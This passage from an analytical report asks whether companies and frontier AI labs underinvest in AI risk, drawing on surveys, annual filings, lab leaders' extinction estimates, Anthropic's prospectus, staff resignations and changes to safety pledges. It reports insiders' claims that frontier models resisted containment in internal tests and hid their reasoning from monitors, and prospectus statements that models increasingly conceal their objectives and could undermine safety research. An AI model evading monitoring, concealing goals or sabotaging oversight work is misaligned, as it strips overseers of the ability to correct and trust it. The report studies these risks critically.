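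We therefore can't tell from the 71% figure whether companies do enough about any risk, or even which risks they are working on. Saeri and colleagues want reporting rules that require companies to say which mitigation addresses which risk, with extra questions for vulnerable sectors and for AI developers. Such rules would make decoupling easier to detect. Saeri and colleagues cite Britain's mandatory emissions reports as evidence that disclosure can change companies' behavior, though the emissions cuts were modest.

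### Risk to the company in annual filings

US securities law requires public companies to describe the most significant risks to their business in an annual report called a 10-K, and a false or incomplete report can lead to fines or lawsuits. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) and found that the share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

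Legal caution may explain part of the tenfold increase in companies mentioning AI risk. The regulator had repeatedly warned companies about misleading statements on AI, and adding a sentence about AI risk is an easy way to protect against a lawsuit. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some may have feared criminals' or competitors' use of AI, while others may have copied standard wording.

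The researchers also read the AI statements of 50 companies closely. On average, a company devoted eleven sentences to legal risks, such as new regulations and copyright claims, eight to competitive risks, and five to harm to society, which included cyberattacks and faulty AI systems. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities, job losses or environmental harm from AI, although the group included the ten largest US technology companies.

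In these filings, companies mainly describe competition as a risk of falling behind. Many, especially the large technology firms, described the heavy and uncertain investment needed to keep up. A board that based its view of AI risk on such a filing would find reasons to move faster. The IT services company Cognizant described safety testing as a financial risk, because testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins".

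The 43% is compatible with the MIT group's finding that most large companies acknowledge no AI risk, because the two studies count different risks. A company that writes only about losing customers to an AI start-up counts in the first study but not in the second, whose 24 categories mostly concern harm to people and institutions. The first study also covers US filers of every size, while the second covers large companies worldwide.

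### Risks that companies call relevant and risks they work on

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents, who had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, indicated which risks they considered relevant and which their organizations were actively mitigating. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, compares their answers with those from the survey a year earlier. Neither survey included respondents from China.

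| Risk | Relevant, previous survey | Mitigated, previous survey | Relevant, latest survey | Mitigated, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 55% | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 53% | 72% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 46% | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property | 57% | 38% | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by AI | not asked | not asked | 44% | 29% |
| Explainability | 40% | 26% | 36% | 23% |
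| Environmental impact | 16% | 4% | 14% | 6% |
| National security | 11% | 4% | 12% | 6% |

The gap is widest for autonomous or unintended actions, which 44% of organizations considered relevant and 29% were mitigating. At least 15% therefore recognized the risk without working on it. The true share could be higher, because some organizations may mitigate a risk that their respondent didn't mark as relevant. In the previous survey, for example, 9% were mitigating risks to physical safety although only 6% considered them relevant.

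The gap between the share of organizations that consider a risk relevant and the share that mitigate it can narrow even when mitigation falls. The gap for privacy shrank from 14 points to 10 because the share that considered privacy relevant fell more than the share that mitigated privacy risks.

The gap for inaccuracy has almost closed. FM magazine's *Investing in generative AI is a balance between risk and reward* reports that in an earlier McKinsey survey of 1,684 people, in April 2023, 56% named inaccuracy as a risk and only 32% were working to reduce it. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement makes sense because customers and staff quickly notice wrong answers, which harm the company. An agent that occasionally exceeds its instructions may cause no visible trouble for months.

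Calling a risk "relevant" is weak evidence that a respondent believes it is high, because the respondent may still think the harm is unlikely or minor. A company can reasonably leave a small risk alone. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it benefits commercially from finding that clients have work to do.

McKinsey's larger annual survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Its chart of AI risks shows which ones organizations work to mitigate but not which ones they consider relevant, so it can't measure the gap between the two. But Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that the companies earning the most from AI worked on more of its risks than others did. These 92 "high performers" were much more likely to be working to mitigate unauthorized or unintended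 actions. They also used AI agents far more, so they had more to guard against. The comparison doesn't show that mitigation made them profitable.

Spending on responsible AI is small even at the largest companies. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of companies with at least $30 billion in yearly revenue expected to spend less than $25 million on it, which is less than 0.1% of their revenue. That might still be enough for a retailer that uses AI to answer customers' questions.

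Asked what held them back, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% named resources or budget, and only 14% named a lack of executive support. The knowledge and training figure suggests that money isn't the only bottleneck. The budget and executive support figures are harder to reconcile, because executives set budgets. But executives can support responsible AI without funding it, and some respondents were probably judging their own bosses or themselves.

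### Whose job it is

Interviews with people who work on mitigation help explain why companies can leave a known risk unaddressed, though the best-known studies predate today's AI agents. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations. Many said their companies acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and measured success in ways that gave staff little credit for preventing harm.

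In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found similar obstacles when they interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Teams organized their work around launches, so ethical concerns competed with release dates. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Workers often had to take a personal risk to raise a problem, even at companies whose official policy encouraged it.

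Responsibility is also split between companies. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). AI products combine parts from many suppliers, and the engineers often thought that someone earlier or later in the chain should answer the questions in ethics guidelines. For example, a hospital might buy an image model to detect skin cancer, and the model might be less accurate on darker skin. The hospital can't retrain it, and the developer may not know that anyone is using it for diagnosis. Patients can then get worse care even if the hospital and the developer both do their own jobs properly.

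Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly observed that the largest technology companies, in their 2024 filings, often attributed harm from AI to third parties. Meta warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use its AI technology. This can be true, since a developer can't supervise everyone who downloads a freely available model, but Meta still chooses whether to release the model.

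The experts in the Delphi study gave their highest responsibility ratings to both the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Developers can therefore wait for regulation while regulators wait for developers' expertise. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable, so the groups rated most responsible are not the ones most exposed to harm.

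Naming an owner for AI risk within a company may help. McKinsey scored organizations from 1 to 4 on how developed their responsible-AI practices were. Those with the clearest owners, such as a dedicated AI governance role, averaged 2.6, while those with no accountable function averaged 1.8. Diffusion of responsibility predicts this gap, but the gap is weak evidence that having a clear owner improves practices, because a company that already cares about AI risk is more likely to appoint one and the score itself includes governance. Only 5% of organizations had no designated owner, so the lack of one can't explain most of the unmitigated risks.

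### Which companies have a gap

In the surveys, the gap between belief and action is clearest for ordinary business risks, such as unintended actions by AI. There is a gap for cybersecurity too, where at least 11% of organizations considered the risk relevant but weren't working on it. Much of the damage would fall on the organizations themselves, so some of them are probably underinvesting even if only their own interests count. Others may have judged the risk too small to justify the cost of mitigation.

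Most companies that use AI haven't said they believe its catastrophic risks are high. Only 12% of surveyed organizations considered national security a relevant AI risk, and 7% considered physical safety one. A food company that never mentions misalignment and spends nothing on it isn't contradicting any stated belief, so incentive timing and diffused responsibility aren't needed to explain its low spending. It may also have little to contribute, since it can't repair a model that another company trained.

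Alphabet and Amazon, two large technology companies that build general-purpose models, both describe dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the same category when they read the companies' 2024 annual filings, and found no mention of it in either. Describing a risk to safety researchers but not to investors is one sign of insincerity. It could also mean that a company's lawyers considered the danger too remote to affect the share price, in which case the company recognizes the risk but doesn't expect it to matter soon.

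## What lab leaders and employees say about the risk

The MIT group's sample of listed companies did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, whose people have talked about catastrophe much more openly than the sampled companies have. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who also leads research at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers in general believe their technology could cause human extinction.

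### Estimates that measure different things

Few of the best-known estimates say both what would happen and by when.

| Speaker | Date | How likely | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | no number | "lights out for all of us", as the worst case | not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10% to 25% | something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization | not stated |
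| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | "10% or 20%" | AI ends humanity | not stated |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible" | "doom", undefined | not stated |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | September 2026 | no number | human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | possibly "in the next few years" |

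Amodei's figures cover more outcomes than Hubinger's because they include catastrophes for civilization that would leave survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a billion people. Press accounts often omit this distinction. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

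The estimates also lack dates, which matters just as much. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27), so Hubinger and Amodei could agree if Hubinger's 10% covers one decade and Amodei's 25% covers about three. But they could still disagree sharply, since Hubinger gave only a lower bound and Amodei didn't say how many of his bad outcomes involve extinction.

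Small changes of wording can also change these numbers a lot. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of AI (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction through AI, so it can't be more likely. An off-the-cuff number from an interview is unlikely to be more reliable than these survey answers. But whether a leader's true figure is 10% or 25% hardly matters to the question of underinvestment, because in Jones's model either would justify some spending unless mitigation barely worked.

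None of these numbers is a company's estimate, and Marks stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Two months later, several lab employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Both accounts could be right if Marks meant senior researchers, or if companies differ. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks well.

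### What they say to whom

If lab leaders and employees were insincere about the risk, what they say should change with the audience. It does change somewhat, but mostly in the opposite direction from what would help a sales pitch.

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability and did not commit the signers to any action, but it put three competitors on record as taking extinction seriously.

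Amodei was more guarded on television in September 2026, when Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, describes the exchange in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). By his account, Amodei turned to whether Coxon had really been criticizing Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, he had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. He may have changed his mind, or he may not consider 25% high, but a viewer would have come away much less alarmed than a reader of the earlier interview.

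Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that its co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public but, when he meets officials, says little more about existential risk than OpenAI's lobbyists do. Samin offers no record of those meetings. If both men are right, Anthropic's leaders express the most concern to colleagues and the least to people who could regulate them. That would be a failure of candor, but not the kind one would expect from people who were inventing the danger.

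### What Anthropic told investors

In September 2026, The State of AI, a news site, argued that existential risk had for five years been an "unusually cheap" thing for Anthropic to discuss, and that the company would now have to describe it in a document that its officers and directors sign. Anthropic filed that document, a share prospectus called a Form S-1, with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Investors can sue a company, its directors and its underwriters if its prospectus misstates or omits an important fact.

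In the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. According to Nolan's account of the filing, Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and carry out more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect it. Anthropic also says that the models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It adds that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry, which is the limit on insurance that the economic models imply.

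Anthropic's prospectus describes AI risk mostly in terms of the business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. The consequences Anthropic lists are safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational damage, all of which "could adversely affect our business". A prospectus treats every danger this way because it is meant to tell shareholders what could happen to their money.

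Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. After Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, regardless of who wins in court.

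According to the cover, a company that the seven founders control will hold 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote out the leadership for spending too much on safety, which weakens one possible excuse for underinvestment. But they can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock.

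Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also infers that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, that its core plan is recursive self-improvement (AI that develops better AI), and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

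The length of the risk factors section in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thinks AI is. The section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But Quantinuum's runs to 50,400 words, and its quantum computers are not widely considered a threat to humanity.

The extinction warning is also less revealing than The State of AI suggests, because a company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for overstating one, and Amodei's public estimates had made this risk very hard to leave out. The filing is better evidence of the company's plans, because misstating them could mislead investors about what they were buying. If Mowshowitz has read it correctly, Anthropic told investors that it sees a danger to humanity and intends to keep pace with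 its competitors anyway.

### The claim that the warnings are marketing

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this claim and rejects them all. In one, warnings about danger advertise how powerful the AI is, because an AI that could kill everyone must also be able to handle office work. In another, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which frightened governments let only a few large companies build AI.

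The timing gives the first version some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* discusses the companies' warnings alongside their new models and their preparations to sell shares. One of those warnings came in a paper by Clark and Marina Favaro on the possible loss of human oversight of AI development. Anthropic also disclosed that by May 2026 its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code being added to the company's systems. That figure could alarm a regulator and also persuade a software company to buy Claude. Warnings can help with hiring too. Samin argues that dozens of the people making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

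The evidence for regulatory capture is weaker. A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would have overridden much of state AI law, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. But one of Nathan Calvin's objections was that it would make it too hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. A company that wants to make blocking harder would do better to call its products safe. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

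Many of the warnings are also older than the companies. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These statements show that the belief didn't begin as advertising for a product, but not that a leader with a trillion-dollar company still acts on it.

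People with no AI products to sell are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. So a lab leader's estimate of 10% or 25% is not unusual in the field.

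Some warnings would make poor advertisements. Calling a product extremely powerful might attract customers, but Hubinger said publicly, weeks before his employer offered its shares to the public, that the company had no plan for controlling the product it was trying to build. Warnings can also invite rules that no lab would want. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

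Critics can accept that lab leaders sincerely believe the risk is high and still object to how they act. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in a declaration against Anthropic. According to the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. This charge of inconsistency has force only if the warnings deserve to be taken seriously.

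### Resignations

Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Leike, who had led the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but Kokotajlo's refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere. Leike's departure is harder to interpret. He soon joined Anthropic, another frontier AI developer, so he evidently objected to how OpenAI treated safety rather than to building frontier AI at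 all.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticized in the same post.

Coxon's testimony about underinvestment is more limited than the headlines about it. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. His account is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's researchers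 believe, but what he says about the company's future conduct is only a forecast.

### Staff who stayed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, he and more than 1,100 other people, nearly all of them AI company employees, signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the signatories are asking for the ability to slow down later rather than a slowdown now.

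The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz cites a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the rest had probably not yet seen the statement, so the low shares don't mean that they disagreed. The ranking fits Coxon's impression that Anthropic's staff take the danger more seriously than OpenAI's.

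Signing the statement is weak evidence that someone thinks the risk is high, because the signatories' views vary widely. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved their comments in *Pacing the Frontier*. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta expected a good outcome but thought the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Soares complained that the statement was "softpedaling", and compared it to engineers advertising better commutes while disagreeing about whether their bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapse.

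More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that by November many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. They said the models had become hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the humans monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the possible consequences of a release feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

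In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Mills describes employees' fears about a decision that executives had not yet made, so the article can't show whether those fears were justified.

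### How insiders explain the gap

Competition is by far the most common explanation among insiders. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, came closest to answering the question directly. He wrote in his comment on the statement that competition seems to force the labs "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks", although most industry leaders put an uncomfortably high probability on disaster. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the real obstacle was a race with China.

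Competition is also the explanation that reflects best on the speaker's employer, which is a reason to treat it with caution. Coxon accepted that the pressure was real but also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pushing ahead. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Someone who considers it inevitable will think their own restraint could change very little.

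The same reasoning applies to individuals. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". In Falk and Szech's experiments, people who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were more likely to take the money and let the mice die. A researcher who expects a colleague to take over the same work can feel the same way about their own choice. Responsibility can also shift from the labs to the state. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI strongly agreed with his company that democratic processes, not individual labs, should determine the pace of AI. The principle is reasonable, but it leaves nobody responsible for the pace while governments do nothing. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* noted that the subject hardly registered in the White House or Congress.

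Some comments fit the capability trap, in which urgent work displaces prevention. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety across the industry gets "reactionary, well intentioned, momentary attention before it's right back to the race". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, described safety teams sprinting every few months to deal with new risks.

The low-returns explanation gets mixed support. Marks said that researchers have no reliable way to align today's systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which might suggest that more money would buy little. But Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on how humans can oversee AI, called oversight a tractable problem that needs more research and more time. Perez also expected to meet problems that would take more time to solve. If time is what's most lacking, a lab can gain it by slowing down,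 but that is the form of mitigation that competition makes hardest. Competition can't easily explain the kind of underinvestment Mowshowitz describes. He thinks the labs are "massively underinvesting" in alignment even by the standard of their own interests, since he expects better-aligned models to sell better.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave a lab can speak more freely than those who stay, but they aren't a random sample of its staff. They are probably more worried than average, and a dramatic account also justifies their decision to leave. Journalists are also less likely to write about a researcher who thinks everything is fine. Two dozen sources would be about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the number of Axios's sources can't show how many employees share their fears.

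Other pressures make concern look rarer than it is. The people most afraid of frontier AI may never apply to a lab, and some who join will resign. Those who stay have careers to protect and often own shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed. Time reported that in 2024 a group of current and former employees complained that confidentiality agreements stopped many from voicing their concerns. They also said that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks come from legal ones. Several chief scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but 267 of its first 1,134 signatories still withheld their names.

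Hubinger and Marks are the hardest to dismiss on these grounds, because they criticized the industry's readiness under their own names while still working in it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport wrote that he found their replies more shocking than the resignation that prompted them. But they are two alignment researchers at Anthropic, the lab that has recruited most heavily among people who fear AI, and neither sets its budget. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab, with executives' answers reported separately, would be much better evidence of what the organization believes.

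## Frontier labs' safety promises compared with their conduct

Outsiders can't observe what the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic privately think about AI risk, but both companies have published safety commitments specific enough to compare with their later conduct. A lab that breaks a commitment has fallen short of a standard it chose for itself, though one that keeps all its commitments may still do too little, because it may have promised too little.

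### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike. The company admitted that it had no way to steer such a system and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to finding one.

OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team that lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to that amount. The team got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1%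 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise in that first year depends on how one reads it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, the team's small share was on schedule. But it is hard to see why a company that planned to deliver the full amount would keep refusing requests, and OpenAI closed the team with more than three of the four years left.

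The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it in full and still used very little of its compute for alignment as its total grew. If that total had doubled every year and OpenAI had delivered the pledge in four equal annual parts, alignment would have received 5% of the company's compute in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth. Even 20% of the 2023 amount every year would have been only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

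Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and a staff revolt brought Altman back. But another said the team had lacked compute from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. The task had a clear owner, which should limit diffusion of responsibility, but the owner also needed control over the budget.

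In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI told the remaining members of the roughly 25-person team that it would reassign them, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts. OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o, the same week. The power struggle explains this cut better than launch incentives do, although those incentives would also lead to cuts in safety work near launches.

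OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They favored rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable research priority, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute. Kahn's sources were anonymous and may have resented losing a budget fight, but Leike complained under his own name that his team had struggled for compute.

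### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was much more detailed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its existing models at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger security and tighter limits on use.

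Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the safeguards for the next safety level weren't ready, the company would pause training. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which directly addressed the problem of incentive timing.

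In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not lower a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were dangerous too, since that would encourage a race to the bottom. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, described the rules as ones the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps their most notable part.

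Anthropic soon widened the exception. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points to a clause in the 2024 policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones passed a danger threshold or was about to. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. This clause made the promise conditional, although its opening wording sounded unconditional for the next sixteen months.

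Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company saw little point in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The policy argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

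The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing third-level safeguards as its own commitment, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. The company also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, and to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board.

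An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The last row of this table shows the case the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
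| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No delay |

Competition discourages safety most in the last case. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and the first row makes that result company policy. The second row is also hard to trigger, because one careless competitor is enough to keep it from applying. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it. The appendix was still in version 3.4 of the policy, which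 took effect in July 2026.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. This looks convenient, though Anthropic had already volunteered to publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

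### Clauses about competitors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, to allow it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

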